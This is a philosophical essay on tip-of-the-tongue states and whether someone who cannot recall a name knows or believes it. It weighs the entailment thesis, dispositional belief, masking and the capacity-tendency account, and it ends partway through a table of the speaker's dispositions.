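# Knowing and believing what one cannot currently recall

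## The question and the cases

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state cannot recall a word or a name but feels sure that she knows it and that it is about to come to her. Psychologists study the state to learn about memory. Philosophers study it because it raises problems for the basic notions of knowledge and belief. Does she know the fact she cannot state, and does she believe it? Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Yet people in this state say "I know it", while "I believe it" or "I think it" would baffle the listener.

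*"Ancona?" Aha! that's her name! Tip-of-the-tongue experiences* (Calabi 2016) describes a typical case. Someone asks a speaker for a surname, and she searches her memory without success, though she is certain that the name will come back in a few moments. She says that she knows the surname but cannot say what it is. Eventually, without having done anything to remove the obstacle, she exclaims "Ancona!" and recognises the name as the one she was looking for. In a variant, she recalls from the start that the name begins with A and that its bearer is Jewish. Because Italian Jews often have the name of a city, she runs through a list, "Asti, Ascoli, Arezzo?", and breaks off with "I know it!"

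The philosophical question concerns the block, the time between the request for the name and the exclamation. In *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, the psychologists Koriat and Nussinson (2014) say the state is of special interest because it has two features that seem inconsistent. The person cannot retrieve the name, and she is convinced that she knows it and that it is coming. Psychologists also use a broader term, feeling of knowing, for any sense of having an answer in memory that one cannot now produce, whether or not it seems about to come.

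### Four neighbouring cases

A normal adult has known since early childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, and she still knows it while asleep. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, use this sum to show how little of what people know they are thinking about at any given moment. Nothing blocks the sleeper's memory, and she would answer correctly if someone woke her and asked.

Kate is sitting a history exam. She has reviewed the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours earlier, but when the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics and nothing comes to her. She writes "1603", which is correct, but she takes it to be a guess. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel 2011) adapts this case from a 1966 example by the philosopher Colin Radford. Kate is nearly the opposite of the Ancona speaker,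 since she produces the answer but has lost her confidence in it.

Suppose next that someone once learned the surname, but disease has since destroyed every trace of it. In *Forgetting*, Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007) distinguish such total erasure from a failure to retrieve what memory still holds, and note that people say "I forgot your name" in both situations. Philosophers stipulate complete erasure in this case. No memory test could establish it, because an untried cue might still bring something back.

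Finally, a man who never learned the surname may feel sure that he did and say "I know it". Calabi allows for such illusory states, in which the word seems to be there although the person has forgotten it or never learned it. The man's experience may be just like the Ancona speaker's, but what she has in memory is more like what the sleeper has. Most of the disagreement is about which of these two similarities matters.

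### Belief, memory and the entailment thesis

An occurrent belief is a thought a person consciously endorses now. A dispositional belief is one she holds without currently thinking of it, as someone asleep still believes that 7 + 5 = 12. Rose and Schaffer take both to be legitimate senses of "believe". A person has only a handful of occurrent beliefs at a time, and often none, but she has an enormous number of dispositional ones, including beliefs about sums she has never worked out.

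The psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew a useful distinction about memory in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Information is available if it is still held in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. They read lists of words to 929 high-school students, with a category name before each word or group of words ("weapons", then "bomb, cannon"). Half of the students then wrote down what they could on blank numbered lines, while the other half had the category names in front of them. The students with the category names recalled more on all nine lists, though on one list the difference was too small to be reliable. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, they recalled 19.8 more words, an advantage of 126%. When the students who had worked from blank lines received the category names for a second attempt,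 their scores also rose on every list but one. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses from the category accounted for only a small part of the gain, which suggests that most of the extra words had been available but were not accessible without the cue.

In the Ancona case, the name comes back unaided, so it was presumably available throughout the block but inaccessible until the block ended. The sleeper's sum is available, and it is accessible as soon as she wakes. A name that disease has erased is neither available nor accessible.

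These two pairs of terms do not correspond exactly. Rose and Schaffer gloss dispositional belief as "information available to mind", a phrase whose meaning hardly matters for the sleeper but matters a great deal for the blocked speaker. She has the belief if the information only needs to be in her memory, but lacks it if she must be able to recall the information when asked.

The entailment thesis is the claim that whoever knows that *p* believes that *p*, where *p* stands for any statement. Rose and Schaffer credit the label to Keith Lehrer (1968) and trace the idea to the proposal in Plato's *Theaetetus* that knowledge is true belief with an account. The textbook analysis of knowledge as justified true belief includes the thesis. Timothy Williamson also accepts it, although he refuses to analyse knowledge into components. The thesis is appealing because it is hard to see how the philosopher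 G. E. Moore, for example, could know that he has hands without believing that he has them. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel object that its defenders seldom argue for it and mostly treat it as obvious until someone produces a convincing counterexample.

The thesis fails as a claim about occurrent belief, since a sleeping person would then know almost nothing. Rose and Schaffer therefore restate it to say that anyone who knows that *p* has a dispositional belief that *p*.

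### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle about the Ancona speaker consists of three claims, each with something in its favour.

1. During the block, the speaker knows that the surname is Ancona.
2. Whoever knows that *p* believes that *p*.
3. During the block, the speaker does not believe that the surname is Ancona.

If *p* is "the surname is Ancona", the first two claims together imply that she believes it, which contradicts the third. Any two of the three are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction.

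The main reason to say that she knows is that the block ends without her consulting anybody or receiving new evidence, and it would be strange if she acquired knowledge of another person's surname just by waiting. The reason to deny that she believes is that, until the block ends, she cannot write the name on an envelope, draw a conclusion from it or assent to it silently. However, William James, whom Calabi quotes, observed that a person groping for a forgotten name immediately rejects wrong candidates. Someone who turns down "Arezzo" immediately is behaving, in that respect, like someone who believes that the name is something else.

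Rose and Schaffer's treatment of Kate suggests giving up the claim that belief is missing. They think Kate believes the date all along and panic masks the belief, as packing can keep a glass from breaking when struck even though the glass is still fragile. If the same is true of the Ancona speaker, she knows and believes, and the block only keeps the belief from showing.

Radford gave up the entailment thesis instead, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel follow him with a qualification. They hold that a person can know something without believing it, or while being at most an in-between case, where it is not quite right to say that she believes it or that she doesn't. On this view, the ordinary claim "I know it" can be true of the surname without any hidden belief.

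One could also deny that the speaker knows the surname. On this view, a person who cannot use a fact when she needs it does not know it, and the speaker will know the surname again once she remembers it. A defender of this view has to explain how she regains knowledge without learning anything, and must avoid implying that a sleeping person does not know arithmetic.

A fourth position is that all three claims are incomplete. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and mutters "I know this, don't tell me..." If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. On the simple assumption that someone who believes a thing can answer the questions it settles, Jack should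 be able to answer both questions if he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he doesn't. In fact he answers only the second. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's mind has to specify which information he can access for which purpose.

They index information in this way but are more cautious about the word "believe", because they think no simple rule connects it to a table of what a person can access. But suppose that "knows" and "believes" both carry a tacit reference to a task. For the task of recognising the surname when she hears it, the Ancona speaker knows and believes that it is Ancona, but for the task of producing it she does neither. The entailment thesis then holds within each task, and the contradiction disappears, because "she knows" is true of recognition and "she does not believe" is true of production.

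### Asking about belief without giving the name away

It is hard to decide between these positions by asking the speaker, during the block, whether she believes it, because in English the question has to include the name she can't recall. The linguistics paper *Picky predicates* (Theiler, Roelofsen and Aloni 2019) begins from a familiar contrast: Bill can know *that* Mary has eaten, know *whether* she has eaten or know *what* she has eaten, but he can only believe *that* she has eaten. So a questioner can ask "Do you know what her surname is?" without giving the surname, but "Do you believe what her surname is?" is ungrammatical. He has to ask "Do you believe that her surname is Ancona?" The speaker will answer "Yes, Ancona!", but hearing the name has ended the block, so her answer is poor evidence of what she believed during it.

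There are ways around the grammar, but none helps much. "What do you think her surname is?" is grammatical, but it is a request for the name, which she still cannot give. A philosopher might ask whether she *has a belief about* what the surname is. If she says yes, that is probably because she feels that she knows, in which case her answer is not evidence of belief independent of that feeling.

The contrast is also less strict than linguists have usually supposed. Theiler and colleagues set aside exceptions such as "You won't believe who won!", and White (2021), in *On believing and hoping whether*, collects examples from several genres of text in which "believe" and "think" take clauses beginning with words like "whether" and "who". White is arguing against a group of theories about why the two verbs should exclude such clauses. Even given his examples, "Do you believe what her surname is?"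 is still an unnatural question to ask someone who is trying to recall a name.

The claim that the speaker does or does not believe that the surname is Ancona therefore has to come from a bystander who knows the surname. Strictly, the same is true of the claim about knowledge in the puzzle. The speaker can say that she knows what the surname is, but someone else has to take the short further step of saying that she knows that it is Ancona.

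The grammar of the two verbs may thus partly explain why "I know it" sounds right and "I believe it" sounds wrong. "I know her surname" means that the speaker has the answer, whereas "I believe her surname", if it means anything, means that the speaker accepts the name as real. But grammar cannot be the whole explanation. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked about Kate in the third person and stated the date in both questions, and 87% of respondents said that she knew it, while only 37% said that she believed it.

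### Knowing the fact and knowing that one knows it

When the speaker says "I know it", she is making a claim about her own knowledge. Calabi discusses an account by the philosopher David Rosenthal, who uses the example of Mark Twain's real name. Rosenthal holds that someone with that name on the tip of her tongue is conscious that she knows it, without being conscious of what it is. Knowing that the surname is Ancona is different from knowing that one knows the surname, and a person can have either without the other.

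The man who never learned the name is wrongly convinced that he knows it. Radford's original student, Jean, makes the opposite mistake. He feels quite certain that he knows no English history, but when questioned he gets many of the dates right and concludes with surprise that he knew some after all. If Jean did know the dates, he knew them without knowing that he did. Calabi adds the example of a listener trying to repeat a Xhosa word from a Miriam Makeba song. She does not believe that she knows the word, yet she recognizes it when she hears someone say it. This example is weaker evidence because her trouble is partly that she cannot pronounce the word.

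The speaker's conviction is therefore a reason to think that she knows the surname, but not proof, whatever the feeling behind it turns out to consist of. Her belief that she knows the surname also can't replace the missing belief, because the entailment thesis requires a belief that the surname is Ancona. The man who never learned the name is just as convinced that he knows it.

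## The view that the person both knows and believes

Anyone who holds that the Ancona speaker both knows and believes must say that she still believes, during the block, that the surname is Ancona. She is not consciously thinking the name, so the belief must be dispositional, and they must explain how she can have it when she cannot produce the name on request. Rose and Schaffer defend this position in detail, but for Kate, the panicking examinee, who unlike the Ancona speaker does produce the right answer when she writes down the date.

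### The argument about Kate

Kate is a counterexample to the entailment thesis only if she knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 but does not dispositionally believe it. Rose and Schaffer accept that she knows it, but they hold that she also dispositionally believes it.

Defenders of this view begin with the details that make people say she doesn't believe the answer: her mind goes blank, she has no confidence in the date, and she feels that she is guessing. These details describe her experience in the moment, so they bear only on occurrent belief, which she does lack. Nobody concludes that a sleeper has stopped believing that 7 + 5 = 12, though the sleeper's mind may be just as blank.

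Philosophers have also confused the two senses of "believe" before, in objecting to infinitism, the view that a justified claim needs an endless chain of reasons. Since Aristotle, they had objected that a finite mind cannot hold endlessly many beliefs, until Peter Klein pointed out in 1999 that the beliefs in the chain need not be occurrent. This precedent makes it credible that readers of Kate's story confuse the two senses, though it can't show that they do.

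Answering a bad argument against the view that Kate believes does not show that she does, but her memory gives some reason to think so. She learned the date, and a minute of panic presumably does not destroy what she learned. She may well recall it later that day. Her answer is also correct, and presumably not by luck, since a person with no information about Elizabeth would be very unlikely to guess 1603. Her memory seems to be guiding her answer without her realising it.

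The appeal to memory is awkward for Radford, who thought that the examinee knows without believing. He defended the claim that the examinee knows with the slogan "He remembers, so he knows", and explained that the examinee gives the right answers because he once learned them and they "stuck". Rose and Schaffer reply that Radford has grounds for saying that the examinee remembers, and therefore knows, only if the information stuck, in which case it is there to be believed as well. Anyone who credits the Ancona speaker with knowledge because the name is still in her memory, but denies that she believes it, likewise has to explain what belief requires beyond memory.

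Kate's correct guess of "1603" is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the memory trace behind it might not be a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stephen Stich distinguishes beliefs from psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves, and the trace might be one of these. But it is presumably the same trace that she drew on a few hours earlier, when she recited the date to her friend with full confidence. If it was a belief then, a critic has to explain why a minute of panic would stop it from being one.

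### Why failing to answer does not settle the matter

On a natural test for dispositional belief, a person believes that the surname is Ancona if and only if she would come up with "Ancona" if asked for the surname. The test applies a general account of dispositions, according to which a thing is disposed to react in a certain way to an event if and only if it would react that way if the event happened. Sugar is soluble, for example, because it would dissolve if put in water. Kate fails this test for belief because she cannot recall the date when asked for it on the teacher's paper.

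The simple account was fairly standard until the early 1990s, as Rose and Schaffer point out, so the philosophers who first argued about the examinee had some reason to treat a blank mind as decisive. In 1992 Mark Johnston described a fragile glass that doesn't break when struck because it is carefully packed. The simple account implies that the glass is not fragile, but it plainly is, because the packing masks its fragility without changing the glass itself.

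Philosophers disagree about what should replace the simple account. Niall Paterson argues in *Doxastic Dispositions* (2018) that no statement of the form "if this happened, that would happen" is equivalent to the claim that a thing has a disposition, however many qualifications one adds. Others still hope to find a more complicated statement that works. Kate's defenders need only the point both sides accept, that the simple account fails.

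In Rose and Schaffer's use of the example, the exam question corresponds to the blow, recalling the date to the shattering, and panic to the packing. They picture Kate's beliefs as sentences in a "belief box" and say the box is in order, and that panic has only clogged "the pipeline from the belief box to consciousness". They count the parallel between Kate and the glass as a third reason to think she believes.

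The comparison with masking is better understood as an answer to an objection. A steel block in the same packing would also survive a blow, but nobody would say that the packing masks its fragility. People call the glass fragile because they know what it is made of and what would happen without the packing. Similarly, there must be independent grounds for thinking that Kate has a belief before anyone can say that panic is masking it. The grounds already given are her memory and her correct answer.

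### The blocked surname

The Ancona speaker produces no answer, so there is no correct guess to explain. The closest substitute is the way she searches. In the variant with the list of cities, she tries "Arezzo" and does not accept it, although it fits both of her clues. Perhaps the stored surname keeps her from accepting it. But she might also pass over "Arezzo" merely because it does not sound familiar as this woman's name, which would not require any trace of the right name.

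The way the block ends is better evidence, because a name that comes back unaided was presumably in her memory all along. The case for belief therefore depends more on memory storage than it does in Kate's case.

It is also less clear what masks the Ancona speaker's belief. In Rose and Schaffer's account, masks are extrinsic factors, as packing is extrinsic to a glass. Panic fits this account reasonably well, because it interferes with Kate's memory from elsewhere in her mind. But the Ancona speaker may be calm, and her trouble may be a weak connection within memory itself, between what she knows about the woman and the sound of the surname. A critic could then say that she is more like a toughened glass than a packed one, because if the belief is a disposition to bring the name to mind, a weak connection looks like a defect in the disposition.

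A defender of the view that she both knows and believes can reply that her belief consists in what she has stored, and that the connection is only a means of retrieving it. This reply separates belief from recall more sharply than the example of the glass does, and it needs the support of a theory of belief.

A defender of this view also has to explain why the person says "I know it" and not "I believe it", if both are true. Some philosophers once inferred from remarks like "I don't believe it, I know it" that knowledge excludes belief. Rose and Schaffer give the now usual reply, which draws on H. P. Grice's theory of conversation. Someone who says "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it" is rejecting the weaker description because a stronger one is true, without denying that having all of it includes having some.

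"I believe it" might similarly be true of the Ancona speaker but too weak. This explains why she would prefer "know", but it doesn't fully explain why "I believe it" would baffle a listener. A remark that is too weak is usually easy to understand, whereas the listener here would wonder what "it" meant.

### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalism is the theory of belief that best suits this view. On a simple version, which *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016) uses as an illustration, a parent believes that her daughter is at school if a representation with that content is stored in her mind, ready to become active when relevant. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, adds that the believer must be related to the representation in a way that tends to make her act and think as if its content were true. The "belief box" is a metaphor for this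 relation, which distinguishes what a person believes from other things in her memory, such as a rumour she never believed.

If the representation "her surname is Ancona" stays in the belief box during the block, the speaker believes it, even if she can do little with it for the moment and her behaviour shows no sign of it. Dispositionalists hold instead that a belief consists in a person's dispositions to act and react. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) criticise a version that counts thoughts and feelings among these reactions, as well as overt behaviour. The blocked speaker would feel relief on hearing the name and would correct anyone who wrote it as "Arezzo", but she lacks many of the usual reactions. A dispositionalist who thinks that she believes must therefore say that the block masks her dispositions to have them.

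For most beliefs the two theories agree, because a person who has stored something also has the matching dispositions. *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* considers the suggestion that they disagree only in marginal or hypothetical cases, which may not matter much, and rejects it as conceding too much. The theories disagree about blocked names, which are neither hypothetical nor rare.

One argument for stored beliefs appeals to simplicity, and it applies easily to the surname. Suppose a woman puts her phone in her pocket, thinks about other things for an hour, and reaches for it when it rings. As Frise explains, it is simpler to suppose that she kept the belief that the phone was in her pocket than that the belief disappeared and later formed again. The Ancona speaker presumably believed yesterday that the surname was Ancona, and she believes it after her exclamation. If she did not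 believe it in between, the belief disappeared at about the time someone asked for the name and came back without new evidence. Frise himself rejects the argument because he thinks memory rebuilds its contents at recall instead of keeping them, but the argument is a good one if memory does keep them.

Storing a claim cannot be enough for believing it, since people also remember claims they reject. Daniel Weiskopf makes a related point in a comment on a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. He discusses Dotto, a character who retrieves a name to match a face. Weiskopf thinks Dotto remembers the name but does not believe it is the person's name, because belief requires him to endorse what he has retrieved. The Ancona speaker cannot endorse a name she has not retrieved.

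A defender can reply that the person endorsed the claim when she learned it and has had no reason to change her mind since. If belief required a fresh endorsement at every moment, a sleeping person would have no beliefs either. The reply assumes that an endorsement can persist without being renewed, which is part of what representationalists mean when they say that a representation is in the "belief box".

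### Two earlier defences

Rose and Schaffer know of only two earlier philosophers who said that the examinee both knows and believes. In 1966 Cohen suggested that people deny that she believes because they apply a short-term criterion, based on how she behaves at that moment. She does believe by a long-term criterion, which considers her behaviour over a longer period.

Cohen's suggestion extends easily to the surname. The speaker may have greeted the woman by name and written the name on envelopes for years, and will be able to do so again in a few moments. The block is a brief lapse by comparison. His criterion also has the advantage that it requires no theory about what memory contains. But it is too coarse to establish whether the speaker still held the belief during the block, because the speaker's behaviour over the years would be the same if the belief had been lost for a minute and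 then regained.

David Armstrong proposed in 1969 that Kate may hold contradictory beliefs, both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that Elizabeth did not. On his account, people correctly notice that Kate believes Elizabeth did not die in 1603, but wrongly infer that Kate doesn't also believe Elizabeth did. Armstrong is right that believing something is false differs from not believing it, since a person with inconsistent beliefs has both of them. But it is doubtful that Kate's story fits his account, because someone who thinks she is guessing need not believe that her guess is wrong.

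Armstrong's proposal does not help with the surname case, because the Ancona speaker does not believe that the surname is something other than Ancona. Armstrong did not rely much on the examinee case, which he thought too unclear to test a philosophical analysis.

### Information that cannot be reached

Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief as "information available to mind", which they sometimes expand to information available to mind *for endorsement*. An obvious objection is that the blocked speaker has no surname to endorse. They anticipate this objection in Kate's case and reply that a mask prevents her from reaching the information. "Available" must therefore mean something weaker than "retrievable now". In one of their surveys, they explained "believe" to respondents as holding the information in mind "even if she could not access it".

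This makes their use of "available" close to Tulving and Pearlstone's, for whom information is available if it is still in memory. On this use, the Ancona speaker believes, but so does anyone who retains a trace of something she could never recall again. Paterson complains more generally that misuse of the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief has led philosophers to attribute too many beliefs to people.

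The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers set a stricter standard when they argued that a person's beliefs can extend into a notebook. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember, including the address of a museum. *Epistemic Presentism* (Palermos 2018) quotes the conditions for such a resource. It must be reliably available and typically used, Otto must more or less automatically endorse what he finds there, and the information must be "easily accessible as and when required". If the notebook were stuck shut when Otto needed the address, the last condition would not be met. By the same standard, the Ancona speaker does not believe that the surname is Ancona while she cannot recall it.

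A defender can reply on her behalf that Clark and Chalmers wanted to know when a notebook is enough like memory to count as part of someone's mind. Their conditions need not apply to every item in ordinary memory at every moment. If they did, people would lose beliefs whenever recall faltered and regain them when it returned. But the conditions were meant to capture what makes ordinary memory a source of beliefs, and easy access is one of them, so a defender who relaxes that condition has to say by how much.

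A possible compromise, based on the idea of masking, is to count information as available if the person could retrieve and endorse it but for some interfering factor. This covers the blocked surname and excludes a name that disease has erased. It works only if the interfering factor can be identified independently. Otherwise almost any forgotten fact would count as available, since the person would recall it if it weren't for whatever stops her.

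### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

Another objection is that the Ancona speaker may have only a disposition to form the belief. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe in a 1994 paper. *Rational Belief*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives an example of a dispositional belief. The reviewer believes that his computer has a qwerty keyboard even when he isn't thinking about it. Someone with only a disposition to believe something does not believe it yet, but would in the right conditions. For example, most people have never considered whether 68 + 57 = 125, but many would believe it as soon as they thought about it.

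Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe partly by how a person arrives at the thought. She retrieves a dispositional belief from memory, but she can arrive at a statement she is only disposed to believe through a process that forms a new belief, such as inference. A disposition to believe is also more than a general ability to learn, because she already has the basis for the belief and need only think of the statement to believe it.

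The distinction exposes a tension in Rose and Schaffer's position. They count sums that a person has never considered among her dispositional beliefs, although no one has stored these sums one by one. Yet their argument about Kate relies on her having stored the date. Audi would class the unconsidered sums as dispositions to believe and Kate's date as a dispositional belief. Their argument about Kate can survive this correction, because it needs only the date to count as a dispositional belief. The correction may even help the argument by removing the suspicion that "dispositional belief" covers everything a person could easily come to think.

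A blocked surname counts as a dispositional belief if one considers how it comes back, since the speaker remembers "Ancona" rather than working it out from evidence. But Audi's test concerns how a statement is accessible, and during the block she can neither remember the surname nor work it out. To apply the test, one has to ask how she would reach the surname once the block was gone. That requires assuming that the block is an obstacle and not a loss, and a critic who disputes this will not accept the verdict.

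Her list of cities complicates the matter further. Suppose she had gone on from "Arezzo" to "Ancona" and recognised the surname there. She would have inferred only a list of possibilities from her knowledge of Italian geography, and her conviction that "Ancona" was correct would have come from memory. A man who had never learned the surname could produce the same list, but he would have no reason to stop at "Ancona". Her case is therefore still closer to retrieval than to forming a belief on new evidence.

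Palermos rejects dispositional beliefs. He argues that people believe and know only what they are currently thinking, and that everything in memory is a disposition to believe. On this view, nobody knows what she had for breakfast until the question comes up, and the Ancona speaker neither knows nor believes during the block. Audi himself briefly considered the idea that the distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe is largely artificial, because dispositions to believe may be enough to explain what people do.

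Palermos explains the contrary impression as an illusion caused by how quickly the answer comes when someone asks. He compares it to vision, which seems sharp all the way to the edges because a person sees detail wherever she looks. Even if this explanation works for breakfast, it does not cover a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which the person has a strong impression of knowing but the answer does not come. Palermos would need another account of that impression. His view also denies not only that the sleeper has beliefs but that she knows that 7 + 5 = 12, which is a serious drawback.

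### When a mask becomes a loss

Objects can gain or lose dispositions as well as have them masked. In Paterson's examples, a match may stop being flammable once it has been struck, and a steel rod may become fragile if it gets cold enough. The packed glass will break if someone removes the packing and strikes it, but the used match will not light again unless something is restored to it.

The same contrast applies to names. If a surname returns when the speaker relaxes or stops trying, nobody has restored anything, and it makes sense to say the block masked her belief. If disease has erased the name, someone has to teach it to her again, and the resulting belief is new. Cues fall between these two cases. The cue "weapons" that Tulving and Pearlstone gave students did not tell them the word "bomb", so it mostly helped them retrieve what they already had. But if the Ancona speaker could recover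 the surname only by hearing all of it, the listener would have supplied the name and she would only have recognized it.

How long a mask lasts does not matter in itself, since a glass packed away for a century is fragile the whole time. But a man of seventy may retain some trace of his first teacher's name, although no ordinary reminder would bring it back. If masks can last indefinitely, the defender faces the uncomfortable result that he may still believe that this was her name. Rose and Schaffer do not say whether he does. They describe Kate's difficulty as temporary and say that panic has presumably not destroyed her memory irrevocably, but much ordinary forgetting is neither temporary nor known to be irrevocable.

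A defender could accept that the old man believes it, or require that a person be able to recover the information by ordinary means within a reasonable time. That requirement would make access part of belief after all, though in a relaxed form. The Ancona speaker would still meet it, since her block ends within moments. But during the block, neither she nor anyone watching can be certain that the surname will come back.

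## The view that the person knows without believing

A philosopher can hold that belief requires ready access to a fact but knowledge does not. On this view, the Ancona speaker knows throughout the block that the surname is Ancona, but she does not believe it, or does not clearly believe it, until the name returns. This view rejects the entailment thesis. The philosophers who first rejected that thesis were thinking of examinations, in which someone gives the right answer without confidence. Their arguments need adapting to fit the Ancona speaker, who is confident but gives no answer.

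### From oral examinations to Jean

In 1953 the philosopher A. D. Woozley remarked that if knowing required being sure, examiners had credited many candidates in oral examinations with knowledge they did not have. As Rose and Schaffer note, he was arguing against the claim that knowledge requires certainty. Certainty differs from belief, since a hesitant candidate may well believe her answer. Woozley seems to have wavered even about certainty, because *Is the Definition of Knowledge Circular?* quotes a definition in which he lists being sure as a necessary condition of knowing.

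Colin Radford's 1966 paper "Knowledge – By Examples" presents the case of Jean, which Ambardekar recounts in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, thinks that he knows no English history. When Tom quizzes him, he needs prompting, hesitates, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong. He gets five out of ten right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, and supposes that he might have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere". Radford held that Jean knew the date, and most readers think he also held that Jean did not believe it.

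Jean is a less convincing example than Kate, who had revised the date and recited it that day, because he gets half the answers wrong and cannot tell which half. Ambardekar doubts that Jean has enough evidence to know the date, and adds a dilemma. If Jean has a good reason to doubt his answer, that reason undermines his claim to know it. If he has no reason, his doubt is irrational and may be a symptom of a deeper fault that would also prevent him from knowing the date. The second half of the dilemma is weaker, since people have groundless doubts about single facts without any wider fault in their thinking.

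This dilemma does not arise for the Ancona speaker, because she is sure that she has the answer and has not considered "Ancona" and found it doubtful. In this respect, her case supports Radford's view better than his own example does.

In another respect she is a worse one, because Radford's slogan "He remembers, so he knows" fits her badly. A speaker whose mind is blocked will naturally say, "I know it, I just can't remember it." If remembering means recalling, the slogan gives no reason to think that she knows. By "remembers", Radford meant both that Jean had retained the answers and that he *can* give them. The speaker has presumably retained the surname, but whether she can give it during the block is the point in dispute.

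Armstrong thought the case too unclear to settle anything. He wanted philosophers to build a theory on more secure evidence first and then see what it implied about Jean. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers who could not see this had learned the textbook analysis from too few examples. Rose and Schaffer count David Lewis and Joseph Margolis among the philosophers Radford convinced.

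Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offer a better reply to Armstrong by arguing that unclear cases can be evidence too. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one predicts cases in which someone clearly knows something and it is unclear whether she believes it. If such cases turn up, they favour that theory. This argument works only if some theory makes that prediction.

### Capacities and tendencies

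David Annis objected in 1977 that opponents of the entailment thesis had not explained how knowledge and belief are related if knowing something does not require believing it, and that people rarely abandon an entrenched idea without something to replace it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think the objection is fair and take their answer from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

Ryle held that "know" and "believe" are both dispositional verbs, which describe what a person tends or is able to do, not what is happening in her at the time. But he thought they were of very different types. "Know" is a capacity verb, and it implies that the person can "bring things off, or get things right". "Believe" is a tendency verb and doesn't imply success, since someone can believe that the ice is thin when it is thick.

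A person can have a capacity to do something without tending to do it. Ryle did not conclude from this that a person can know something without believing it, but Margolis did in 1973. He described knowledge as a capacity to provide the right information in the right way, and belief as the likelihood that a person would perform appropriately if asked to. In 2002 Robert Shope proposed an analysis of knowledge that replaces the belief condition with one about a power or capacity.

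Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel call their version the capacity-tendency account and illustrate it with a juggler who can keep six balls in the air, though most of her attempts fail. She knows how to do it because she has the capacity, even though she has no tendency to succeed. They suggest that knowledge of facts works the same way.

Two of their examples resemble the juggler. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed and plans another route, but the next morning he drives straight towards the bridge. He can recall the closure but tends to forget it. Juliet, a professor, has excellent evidence that student athletes are as capable as her other students, and says so openly, but she goes on treating them as less intelligent. She can act on what she has learned but tends not to. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the difference with a storage metaphor, though they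 distrust such metaphors. It is as though knowledge required only having the information stored and available to guide action, whereas belief required using it with some consistency.

Being able to get something right is not always knowing it. A detective who has all the clues may be able to name the culprit by tomorrow, but she does not know today who did it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem in Kate's case by assuming that her answer comes from the right kind of trace of earlier learning. The same condition gives the correct result in the surname cases, because the Ancona speaker's ability depends on having learned the name, whereas a man who never learned it could get it right only by luck.

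The capacity-tendency account also helps explain why a blocked speaker says "I know it". A juggler who has just dropped all six balls may say "I can do this", and everyone will understand her. "I tend to do this" would be odd at that moment, and false. If "know" is a capacity verb, the blocked speaker's remark is like the juggler's "I can do this". This improves on the suggestion that "I believe it" would be true but too weak, because on the capacity-tendency account it need not be true. The grammatical explanation is still needed to help explain the listener's bafflement.

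### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Because "tendency" is vague, the account needs a theory of which tendencies make up a belief. Schwitzgebel (2000) had already developed one in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate many dispositions with this belief, and he sorts them into three kinds. Behavioural dispositions include saying that there is beer in the fridge and going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as saying the sentence silently to oneself or feeling surprised to find the beer gone. Cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions, such as that there is something in the fridge.

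He calls the whole cluster a dispositional stereotype. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. In the same way, being hot-tempered is just fitting a pattern of taking offence quickly and cooling off slowly after a fight. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, but some are more central than others. Even silent assent is not sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they do not understand.

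Someone who has all the dispositions in the profile believes, someone who has none of them does not, and in-between cases have only some. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. It is acceptable to say that she believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but misleading if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all of Ellen's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

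Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of an old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, but later it took effort and sometimes did not come. By the time of writing he needed a prompt, and he expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out of a list. At each of the middle stages he might be completely certain of the number or have no idea, depending on how someone asked. This differs from low confidence, because a gambler who thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning is moderately confident whenever he considers it.

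### The profile of the Ancona speaker

The speaker's dispositions during the block are mixed in much the same way. The table lists some that people would associate with believing that a certain woman's surname is Ancona.

| Disposition | Kind | During the block |
|---|---|---|
| To give the name when someone asks for it | Behavioural | Missing |
| To write the name on an envelope | Behavioural | Missing |
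| To say yes if someone asks whether the name is Ancona | Behavioural | Present |
| To object if someone calls the woman "Arezzo" | Behavioural | Present, but she cannot supply the right name |
| To say the name silently to herself | Phenomenal | Missing |
| To feel relief and recognition on hearing the name | Phenomenal | Present |
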